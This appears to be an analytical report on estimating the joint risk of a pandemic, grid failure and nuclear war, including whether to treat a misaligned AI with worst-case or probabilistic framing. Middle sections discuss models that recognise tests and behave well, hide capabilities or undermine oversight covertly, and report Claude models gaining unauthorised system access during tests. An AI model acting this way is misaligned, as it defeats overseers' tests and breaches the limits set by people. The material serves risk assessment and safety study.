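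Analysts can see dependence directly in the log of failures. Suppose that in 20 runs backup power fails eight times, emergency communications fail seven times, and both fail in six of the runs. If the failures were independent, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, and six or more joint failures would occur by chance about once in 225 tries. With only four runs, the counts are much weaker evidence. If each safeguard failed twice, both times in the same runs, the chance of that overlap under independence would still be one in six.

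An assessor can learn about causes from a single run. If communications failed because their batteries ran flat, that run is enough to show the link exists. The assessor needs more runs only to estimate how often the link matters.

### What exercises miss

Most exercises have too few runs to measure a probability. If a system survives all four runs of an exercise, its true chance of failing could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent and realistic). Even 45 runs have a 10% chance of missing a failure that happens 5% of the time. GridEx runs every two years, so 45 runs would take about 90 years. Having 370 organisations take part doesn't solve this, because they all face variations of one scenario in the same week.

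Results can also vary greatly between organisations. Geller reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (August 2026) that two simulated cyberattacks by CISA's red teams ended very differently. An average of the two results wouldn't describe either organisation well.

Different groups notice different dangers. In Robot Insurgency, players in only one of the four runs pointed out that a rogue AI might already have compromised the communications that any response would need. This danger could easily have gone unnoticed in a single run, even though compromised communications could defeat most of the other safeguards at once.

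Scenario designers have the same problem, and they may rely too much on the news. About a quarter of the banks in the ECB's test included a conflict in the Middle East in their scenarios, perhaps because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February 2026. Searching by computer for the worst combinations can help, since it may turn up a starting point nobody on the design team would have thought of.

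Players also know that it is a game, so they expect an attack and will probably notice it sooner than they would on an ordinary day. For GridEx VIII, PJM told participating operators that they had to be fully dedicated to the exercise. This makes sense for training, but in a real attack the same people would be running the grid, possibly with many colleagues ill. Both differences make an attacker's chance of success look lower than it is. Bias in decisions about war is harder to correct for, because players may be bolder when no one can die, or more cautious when colleagues are watching.

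Organisers may also soften a scenario so that the players can survive it. This is reasonable, since people learn little from an exercise they lose almost immediately. In GridEx, each organisation adapts the events to its own circumstances, which makes the training more relevant but could allow an organisation to leave out a failure it can't handle. An assessor should ask the organisers what they removed and why, and run at least one version that continues until the system fails.

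## Choosing between worst-case and probabilistic framing for a misaligned AI

Worst-case framing assumes that a misaligned AI will attack, as a red-team exercise does. It judges safety by the most harmful action available to an adversary within stated limits, however unlikely that action is. Probabilistic framing weights each outcome by its likelihood. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and could cause a national blackout if it were. It fails a worst-case test, but it may pass a probabilistic one if it is useful enough.

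### Why a misaligned AI makes the choice harder

Copies of one model can share aims and errors wherever they run. Suppose 1,000 copies work in hospitals, utilities and ministries, and each has a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. If the copies were independent, the chance that ten or more are misaligned would be about 1 in 9 million. If they all had the same aims, the chance that all 1,000 are misaligned would be 1 in 1,000. The expected number of misaligned copies is one in both cases, so comparing averages would miss this difference.

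Tests are also less informative about a system that may recognise them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and in half of those cases it can recognise a test and behave well. Aligned models and misaligned models that recognise the test always pass, while other misaligned models pass 30% of the time. One pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 6.7%, but no number of further passes can bring it below 5.3%, which is the remaining chance that the model is misaligned and recognises tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and their risks, warned in March that awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

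There is also no record of campaigns by misaligned AI from which to estimate a frequency. Two years without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 78%, and the models of two years ago were much weaker. There have been smaller incidents, such as the four covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests, after testers had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation.

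In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. This can be read as an argument for either framing. If nobody can estimate the probability, perhaps one should assume the worst, but the worst case has no limit unless someone can say what the AI is able to do.

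### What "worst case" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things. Take an AI that manages a hospital's backup generators.

The worst input is the situation in which the AI performs worst, even if its aims are good. For example, a faulty sensor during a heatwave might lead it to shut down a generator that a hospital needs. Testers can search for such situations, and a human attacker might create one.

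Assuming the worst intentions means assuming that the AI wants the hospital to fail. The assessor then asks what the AI could achieve with the access and skill it has, including by choosing when to act.

The worst outcome is the most harmful thing that could follow by any route. For example, a hospital's failure might worsen an epidemic, which might weaken the government and cause it to lose a war. An assessor can extend this chain as far as they can imagine, regardless of the AI's motives or abilities.

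Different meanings of "worst case" need different evidence. A test showing that the AI copes well with faulty sensors is no evidence about its intentions, because a hostile system would do its damage in situations it understands. Imagining a terrible outcome doesn't show that this AI could bring it about. When two experts disagree about "the worst case", it helps to check first whether they mean the same one.

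For a campaign, "worst case" means the worst intentions, because an adversary chooses to carry out a campaign. The worst input still matters for the joint probability. If every utility runs the same model, a heatwave that confuses one copy may confuse all of them. This ordinary common cause belongs in the estimate as a shared shock, with a frequency that testers can try to measure.

### The case for assuming the worst

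Security engineers usually assume a hostile opponent because an opponent can choose where and when to strike. If an AI could do serious harm in only one situation in 1,000, that rarity would be reassuring if its errors were random, but a hostile AI could wait for that situation.

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security mindset" in 2008 for the habit of looking for ways someone could make a system fail. His example was a children's ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

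Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea of a security mindset to AI in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Ordinary paranoia means thinking of attacks and blocking each one, while someone with a security mindset tries to make safety depend on fewer assumptions. For example, an ordinarily paranoid engineer might encrypt a file of passwords and guard the key. An engineer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions that nobody can easily turn back into passwords, so that much less depends on the file staying secret.

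One safeguard against joint disasters would be to keep any single AI from controlling both the grid and the hospitals' backup power. That lowers the chance of a double failure whether or not the AI is misaligned, so nobody has to judge its aims correctly. The strongest practical argument for worst-case framing seems to be that it favours safeguards like this, which would still work if the assessor were wrong about the AI.

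Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One is that something is optimising against you, as a codebreaker does. Another is that most possibilities are bad, even without an adversary. For instance, if most ways to train a capable model led to harmful aims, a developer would probably end up with a model that had them.

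The distinction matters here because the second reason is really a claim about likelihood. Someone who holds it thinks that misalignment is probable, and should say how probable. The first reason holds even if misalignment is unlikely, but only for judging what happens once there is an adversary. It gives no information about whether there is one. (Worst-case analysis can also simply be easier, since it doesn't need a probability for every situation. That is a good reason to start with it, but a poor reason to believe the result.)

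*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) bases the case for worst-case framing on standards of evidence. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and good average performance is enough. Safety research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, so a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Researchers can't keep testing a system until it fails when the failure might be irreversible. Navaie therefore wants stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe, and wants reviewers to examine every safety claim as though it were false.

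Current research falls well short of this. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, but the true share of papers citing independent verification is still unlikely to be above about 28%.

Navaie also writes that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception, which is only partly right. In the example above, a pass lowers the overall chance of misalignment but slightly raises the chance that the model is both misaligned and able to recognise tests, from 5% to 5.2%. A pass would raise the overall chance of misalignment only if misaligned models passed more often than aligned ones.

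Navaie's proposal also uses probabilities. Navaie asks researchers to bound "the probability and magnitude" of the worst outcomes, and draws partly on commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. That target is a limit on probability, but Navaie doesn't propose the same figure for AI, which has neither the failure records nor the well-defined failure modes that make it meaningful for aircraft.

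### Why decisions still need probabilities

A worst-case rule can't rank options if it sets no limits on what could happen, because every option then has the same worst case. Suppose a government must choose between using an AI to run its hospitals, using it only for paperwork and banning it. If the AI can do anything imaginable, using it for either job could end civilisation. A ban could too, because another country's AI might do it, or an epidemic that the banned AI would have stopped might spread.

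Schneier made a similar complaint in a 2010 essay on worst-case thinking, two years after his essay on the security mindset. He argued that imagining the worst and then acting as if it were certain leaves out half of the cost-benefit analysis. It also means that anyone proposing an action has to prove that the worst can't happen, and it can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but a country that doesn't build one might run short of power and collapse.

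The two essays are compatible because one describes how to look for weaknesses and the other how to decide what to do about them. An engineer who reports that an AI could shut down a hospital has done the first job well, but whether the hospital should stop using the AI depends on what it would lose by stopping.

For example, suppose the AI saves 500 lives a year, a campaign by a misaligned version would kill a million people, and removing the AI would eliminate that risk. To minimize expected deaths, the hospitals should remove it if the annual chance of such a campaign is above 1 in 2,000. They cannot determine whether the chance is that high by studying only the worst case.

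American security spending after September 2001 shows what can happen when officials ignore this kind of threshold. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined a decade of increases in US domestic security spending that totaled more than $1 trillion. They calculated that the increased spending would be justified only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, assuming each would otherwise have succeeded. They blamed the spending on "probability neglect", including a focus on worst-case scenarios.

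Mueller and Stewart's method applies to AI better than their conclusion does. A car bomb does limited damage, so such spending would have to prevent a great many of them to be justified. The £1 billion-a-year measure against a £1 trillion triple disaster would pay for itself if it prevented one every 1,000 years. Their question, how often the bad event would have to happen for the spending to make sense, is a good one for any safeguard, and we can answer it without knowing the actual probability.

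Someone then has to compare that frequency with an estimate. Malcolm Murray and colleagues describe one way of making such an estimate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

1. Define a scenario in which AI contributes to harm.
2. Break it down into quantities, such as the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, such as scores on tests of skill.
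5. Estimate how far a model with those scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the quantities into a claim such as "a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

Suppose criminals attempt an attack 20 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs £50 million. The expected loss is £10 million a year. If AI triples the success rate, the loss rises to £30 million, and if AI also triples the number of attempts, it reaches £90 million. The calculation shows where the increase comes from, and anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see how much the result changes.

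The method suits human criminals who use AI, and its first extensive application was to cybercrime. It is much harder to apply to a misaligned AI, even though its designers intend it to cover loss of control. The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, which is zero by definition when the threat is a misaligned AI, so there is nothing to scale up. The assessor has to estimate the number of attempts directly, and that number depends on the AI's aims. Combining the quantities also requires accounting for dependence between them, because a model that is unusually good at one step of an attack will often be unusually good at the others.

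Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that probability estimates of existential risk from AI should have any role in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. One can count past cases, but none resemble human extinction by AI. One can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. Using forecasters with good records doesn't solve this, because success at predicting ordinary events doesn't show that someone can tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk. They would rather governments adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

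Much of this seems right for extinction, and it applies to a triple disaster too. But governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that declines the £1 billion measure is acting as if the measure would lower the annual chance of a triple disaster by less than 1 in 1,000. It can defend this without a precise estimate by showing that the chance itself is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000, or that another use of the money would do more good. The objection does succeed against false precision. If an estimate of 3% could as easily have been 0.03%, it should not settle any decision that depends on the difference.

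### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report how much they don't know alongside any probability. He starts by asking how likely you are to roll a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

One side of the die certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls the belief, is 1/6. Two sides certainly don't have one, so up to four could, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is entirely due to the hidden sides, so you could close it by looking at them, but not by learning that someone else is worried about the die.

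Belief and plausibility are measures from Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn writes an expert's judgement as a triplet of the certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), the certainty that it won't (N) and the ignorance (I), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. To get a single probability, he ignores I and divides C by C + N.

One use is to find out what experts disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. The two groups could still agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

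| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups differ only about how much evidence there is for safety. The triplets are invented, and Lohn thinks the real groups probably disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe as well. Asking each expert how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't, would have settled whether they did.

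The table also shows a weakness of the single probability. The concerned group's 25% comes from comparing two tiny amounts of evidence, 0.05% and 0.15%, so a small change in either could double or halve it. A policymaker who saw only the 25% would not know this.

Combining several experts' triplets can bring back a false assumption of independence, the mistake this kind of estimate most needs to avoid. Suppose one expert assigns 15% belief to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to ignorance. The standard rules treat the experts as independent and give a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. That is reasonable if each has seen different evidence. But if ten experts each assign 15% because they read the same worrying article, the same calculation gives 80%. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who share their evidence. It behaves roughly like an average,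 so ten identical opinions would stay at 15%.

The choice of rule also matters when experts contradict each other. If the same two experts had instead assigned their remaining 85% and 80% to safety, Dempster's rule would give 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict between them as ignorance, would give a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also says that experts' beliefs and plausibilities may be less accurate than their probabilities, which they have had more practice estimating.

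The larger problem is how to act on a plausibility. Before you have looked at any side of the die, the belief in a star is 0% and the plausibility is 100%. Someone who acts on plausibility alone will therefore fear most whatever they have studied least, which comes close to unlimited worst-case thinking. Belief and plausibility are more useful for deciding what to investigate and for warning a decision-maker that a probability rests on little evidence.

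### How the framings apply to Anthropic's claim of low risk

Anthropic's published risk judgements can be used to compare the two framings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the estimate of risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It covers models up to 15 July 2026, including one used only within the company.

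The report mostly uses a probabilistic framing, but gives likelihoods in words instead of numbers. Anthropic distinguishes between misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For these it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would limit the harm. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it. Anthropic's overall rating therefore depends heavily on this misalignment being absent, and its assessment is much less reassuring if one assumes the worst intentions.

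Someone applying the audit for hidden independence would focus on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. Several later claims depend on this one, because seeing no misbehaviour is reassuring only if any misbehaviour would be visible.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that this claim is wrong. If it is right, there is a 1% chance of unknown misalignment and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. If it is wrong, those chances are 20% and 80%. Averaged over both cases, the probability of unknown misalignment is 1.95% and the probability that the safeguards fail is 13.5%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.26%, but the true chance of both is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.9%, which is more than three times as high. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't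 multiply any probabilities. But a reader who sees "very unlikely" next to "somewhat likely to be mitigated" may well combine the two as if they were independent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

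So Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Anthropic relied largely on the models probably not having harmful aims. METR's reasoning is closer to a worst case, within limits, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe even if it has harmful aims. This argument requires less trust in tests that a model might recognise, but it stops holding as models become more capable. METR (2025) had already relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed with the pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

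The limit seems to be getting harder to establish. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, notes that models have saturated the company's best task-based tests of automated research, so those tests can no longer show how capable a stronger model is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

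METR's agreement adds less than a second opinion normally would. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. Suppose each organisation were 80% certain that there would be no catastrophe and treated the remaining 20% as ignorance. Combining their views would cut the plausibility of a catastrophe from 20% to 4% if they had used separate evidence, but it should stay near 20% because they used the same evidence. METR's November review of automated research had extensive access to non-public data, so its agreement on that question counts for more.

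Anthropic's rating covers eight pathways, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws to help later models and undermining decisions within major governments. None of them is a campaign to combine a pandemic, a blackout and a war, although some could be steps towards one. The report also treats misalignment, automated research and chemical and biological weapons in separate sections, as a national risk register would. It would therefore be a mistake to take "low" as the value of c in the campaign model, or to apply it to other companies' models or to those Anthropic has released since.

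### A worst case within limits, weighted by probability

The two framings can share the work if each handles the part it is good at. The assessor assumes the worst about what a misaligned AI would do, but estimates how likely the AI is to be misaligned and sets a limit on what it can do. Since nobody can be sure of the limit, the estimate also needs the chance that it is wrong:

annual chance of disaster ≤ m × (e + (1 − e) × d)

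Here m is the probability that the model is misaligned in a way that could lead it to attack. The limit states what the model could use, such as its skill, the systems it can reach, and its time and money. Within that limit, d is the highest chance that any plan has of causing the disaster in a year. Finally, e is the chance that a misaligned model would exceed the limit, in which case the formula assumes it succeeds.

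Suppose m is 2% and d is 1 in 10,000. If the limit were certain to hold, the annual risk would be at most 2 in a million. If there is a 1% chance (e) that it doesn't hold, the risk rises to about 200 in a million, nearly all of it from e. Searching harder for the worst plan within the limit would hardly change this estimate, but better evidence about whether the limit holds could.

The value of e should be the chance that tests underestimate a misaligned model, which may have had a reason to hide what it can do. A developer might mistakenly use the rate for all models. If that rate is 1% but the chance for a misaligned model is 10%, the formula should give a risk of about 2,000 in a million, not 200. In the example of the hospital AI that saves 500 lives a year, the threshold was 1 in 2,000, or 500 in a million. Keeping the AI would be justified if e were 1%. If e were 10%, the hospitals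 could no longer rule out that they should remove it, but the result wouldn't prove that they should, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

An assessor should use one value of m for all copies of a model. If two companies' models learned from similar data or from each other's outputs, their values of m are probably linked. For a combined disaster, the limit has to cover how many systems the AI can reach at once. A limit set by testing the AI against one hospital or one utility at a time could be accurate for each but far too low for both together.

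Evidence about m will often be so thin that a range is more honest than a single number. If an expert assigns 1% to misalignment, 69% to alignment and 30% to ignorance, Lohn's formula gives a 1.4% probability of misalignment, while the belief is 1% and the plausibility is 31%. With e at 10%, the upper limit on the annual risk is then between 0.1% and 3.1%, depending on how one treats the ignorance. This wide range suggests that learning more about the model's aims could be very valuable to a government.

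### When each framing suits

Worst-case framing within capability limits suits design decisions, especially when a safeguard is cheap. If putting the grid and the hospitals' backup power under separate control costs £2 million, few governments would need an estimate of m before paying. This framing also suits irreversible actions and access that would let one system affect several sectors at once. Anyone making a safety claim of this kind should state the capability limit and when it will be checked again, because it may stop holding within months.

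Probabilities are necessary when protection against one danger takes money from protection against another. A health ministry can't choose between vaccines and AI safeguards, or decide whether to give up a useful system, by comparing worst cases. Probabilities also suit shared errors, such as those that occur when a heatwave confuses every copy of a model, because nobody chooses when they happen and testers can estimate how often they would.

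If m is too uncertain for anyone to defend even a rough range, a government can look for an option that does tolerably well across all the values it can't exclude. Uncertainty sets for attackers who may know more than the defender work the same way. An unlimited worst case is best kept for the start of the work, when a team is listing scenarios and the most likely mistake is leaving one out.

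## A worked estimate from inputs to report

Suppose a British minister asks how likely it is that a severe pandemic, a national grid failure and a major nuclear war will all happen in the same year. This estimate starts from published figures instead of the 1% chance that the running example gave each disaster to keep the arithmetic simple. The figures for campaigns, and for how one disaster affects another, are still illustrative because nobody has measured them.

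In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND's study of six hazards for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) decided against putting probabilities at the centre. They argued that the evidence is too sparse, and that comparing such different hazards by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". That is a good reason to distrust this estimate's final number, but the working is still useful because it shows which missing evidence matters most.

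### Converting the published figures

The sources cover different periods. If a disaster has probability P over n years and the risk is the same every year, its annual probability is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. He considers 10% too high because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war, as it had. He considers 0.1% too low because the world would then face about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in the roughly 1,000 years before a nuclear war became likely, and he doubts that it would survive them all.

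This argument depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure implies an annual risk of 0.015%. Kennedy's implies 0.5% to 0.8%, if any war would have become nuclear. Hellman favours the higher estimates, partly because American leaders didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says his approach deserves further study but "has not yet been widely tested".

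Forecasters give lower figures. Willis and colleagues list a survey in which experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) put it at 4%. These come to about 0.1% and 0.05% a year, though some wars that Hellman counts may not qualify as a "catastrophe". The superforecasters' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply an annual risk nearly four times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before, so no single annual rate fits them. The estimate below uses 0.3% a year, between the forecasters' figures and Hellman's.

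Estimates of the annual chance of a pandemic vary mostly with severity, so the assessor has to choose a severity first. Willis and colleagues cite annual chances of 3% for an influenza pandemic like the one in 2009, 1% for one that kills about 6 million people or more, and less than 0.02% for one as deadly as the one in 1918. Here "severe" means at least 6 million deaths, slightly below the 7 million recorded for Covid-19 by September 2023. The 1% covers only influenza, and the British register implies 1% to 6% for a catastrophic pandemic of any kind, so 2% is a reasonable middle value.

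The news site The Record reports that the register puts the chance of a national grid failure at 1–5%. Over the five years the register uses for accidents, that is 0.2% to 1% a year. Britain has never had such a failure, so the figure is a judgement. It also applies to a fairly short blackout, since the trade magazine Professional Security reports that restoring power in this scenario could take up to seven days. An assessor worried about a blackout lasting months would need a different, presumably lower, figure.

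| Annual probability | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major nuclear war | 0.05% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Severe pandemic | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| National grid failure | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| All three, if independent | 0.01 in a million | 0.3 in a million | 18 in a million |

### Links that need no adversary

A nuclear war that involved Britain would probably bring down its grid. Willis and colleagues think industry and infrastructure might be even more vulnerable to nuclear attack than people. If the grid fails in 90% of such wars, and war makes a pandemic no more likely, the chance of all three disasters is 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 54 in a million. That is 180 times the product of the three marginal probabilities, before adding any campaign.

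This link also helps check the inputs. If Hellman's 1% were right, nuclear war alone would cause a national grid failure in 0.9% of years, which is almost the top of the register's range. At 3%, the figure would be 2.7%, well above that range. So either the register's figure leaves out nuclear war or the two sources are inconsistent. The first seems more likely, because the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* classes the risk under "accidents and system failures". With the middle values, war would add 0.27 percentage points to the grid's 0.5%.

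### Counting attacks only once

Although the register classes grid failure as an accident, Professional Security gives a malicious cyberattack as one possible cause. Adding a separate term for campaigns could therefore count some attacks twice. (It could also affect the conversion, because the register looks only two years ahead for malicious risks. A 1–5% chance over two years would be 0.5% to 2.5% a year.)

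If a published marginal q already includes campaigns, the probability p for an ordinary year should be lower:

p = (q − c × s) / (1 − c)

Here c is the annual chance of a campaign and s is its chance of causing each disaster. With one campaign in 10,000 years and s at 30%, campaigns cause 30 grid failures in a million years, out of 5,000 in total, so the correction hardly matters. With one campaign in 1,000 years and s at 50%, they cause 500, or a tenth of the total. If c × s is larger than q, the inputs contradict each other.

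The correction can matter more for the worst pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an informal 2008 survey that gave a 5% chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100, and a 10% chance of an engineered one doing so. The 10% includes accidental leaks as well as attacks. An assessor who used the combined figure for ordinary years and then added a campaign would count some deliberate releases twice.

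The same problem can affect conditional probabilities. If the 90% chance of a grid failure in a nuclear war already allows for wartime sabotage, the assessor shouldn't count that sabotage again as a campaign.

### Adding a campaign

The model with ordinary years and campaign years needs one change, because a nuclear war would usually bring down the grid. An adversary that causes a war and a pandemic will therefore probably cause a grid failure too. With s at 30%, the chance that a campaign causes all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 8.4%. Cubing 30%, which treats the three disasters as independent within a campaign, would give only 2.7%.

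This table gives the total annual chance of all three disasters, in a million, for illustrative values of c and s:

| Annual chance of a campaign | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 54 | 55 | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 62 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 138 | 291 |

In the middle case, campaigns account for only 13% of the risk. If war and grid failure were otherwise independent, the total risk would be about 3 in a million, and the same campaigns would account for 90% of it. An adversary therefore matters most when little else connects the disasters.

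### Which input drives the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. The starting point is 62 in a million.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of all three, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of nuclear war | 0.05% to 3% | 17 to 548 |
| Chance of a pandemic in a year with a nuclear war | 2% to 10% | 62 to 278 |
| Annual chance of a pandemic | 1% to 6% | 35 to 170 |
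| Annual chance of a campaign | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 55 to 138 |
| Chance that a nuclear war brings down the grid | 50% to 100% | 36 to 69 |
| Campaign's chance of causing each disaster | 10% to 50% | 55 to 78 |
| Annual chance of a grid failure from other causes | 0.2% to 1% | 62 to 62 |

The estimate depends most on the frequency of nuclear war and not at all on the frequency of other grid failures, so better research on ordinary blackouts wouldn't improve it.

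Changing one input at a time can hide the combined effect of errors in several inputs. Raising c alone to its high value adds 76 in a million and raising s alone adds 16, but raising both adds 229.

### The chance that the model is wrong

All these figures assume that the model is sound. Ord and colleagues include the chance that it isn't with this formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

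P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

To estimate P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. If an assessor gives these probabilities of 95%, 87% and 97%, their product is about 80%. Multiplying them this way treats calculation errors as independent of the other flaws, which may be wrong for a team in a hurry. A 20% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic for an estimate with so many guesses in it. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers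 from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

The assessor also needs a probability for the triple disaster if the model is flawed. Suppose it is 300 in a million, roughly what the table gives if a nuclear war makes a pandemic much more likely. The estimate then becomes 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 300, or about 110 in a million. If the 0.3% for nuclear war is right, the Fréchet bounds limit the risk under a flawed model to 3,000 in a million, and the estimate to about 650 in a million.

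A second analysis can reduce the chance of relying on a flawed argument. If a different method gave the same answer and its flaws were independent of the first one's, the chance that both were flawed would be 4%, compared with 20% for one analysis, and the estimate would fall to about 72 in a million. The flaws wouldn't be independent if both analyses took their war figure from Hellman.

### What to report

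The minister needs the assumptions as well as the number:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A pandemic with at least 6 million deaths, a national grid failure and a major nuclear war involving Britain, all in one year |
| Best guess | About 110 in a million a year, including a 20% chance that the model is flawed; 62 in a million without it |
| Range | 3 to 3,250 in a million, with every input at its lowest or highest value and no allowance for a flawed model (at the low end a nuclear war makes a pandemic no more likely; at the high end it raises the chance to 10%) |
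| Dependence assumed in the 62 in a million | A nuclear war brings down the grid 90% of the time but doesn't make a pandemic more likely |
| Adversary assumed | One campaign in 10,000 years, with a 30% chance of causing each disaster directly (illustrative) |
| If all three were independent | 0.3 in a million |
| What would change the estimate | A nuclear crisis, evidence about pandemics in wartime, or signs that someone could cause both a pandemic and a war |

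A nuclear crisis could quickly make the estimate out of date. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably carried more than a tenth of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years, which makes it about 80 times as dangerous as an average month. The report should therefore include a date and describe the figure as an average over calm and dangerous years.

The British register shows likelihood in five bands with error bars, as in the Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network*. Over five years, the best guess is about 0.05%, which is in the lowest band (below 0.2%), so without the error bar the minister would see only the lowest rating. The top of the five-year range is about 1.6%, which is in the third band (1–5%).

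The National Academies committee notes that more information can increase uncertainty, for example by revealing a new way for a system to fail, so a wider range in next year's report wouldn't necessarily mean the work had got worse.

### How the estimate affects spending on defences

Some defences help in several disasters. For example, Willis and colleagues list stocks of food and supplies as a way to cope with both nuclear war and solar storm damage to the grid. The case for such defences gets stronger as joint disasters become more likely.

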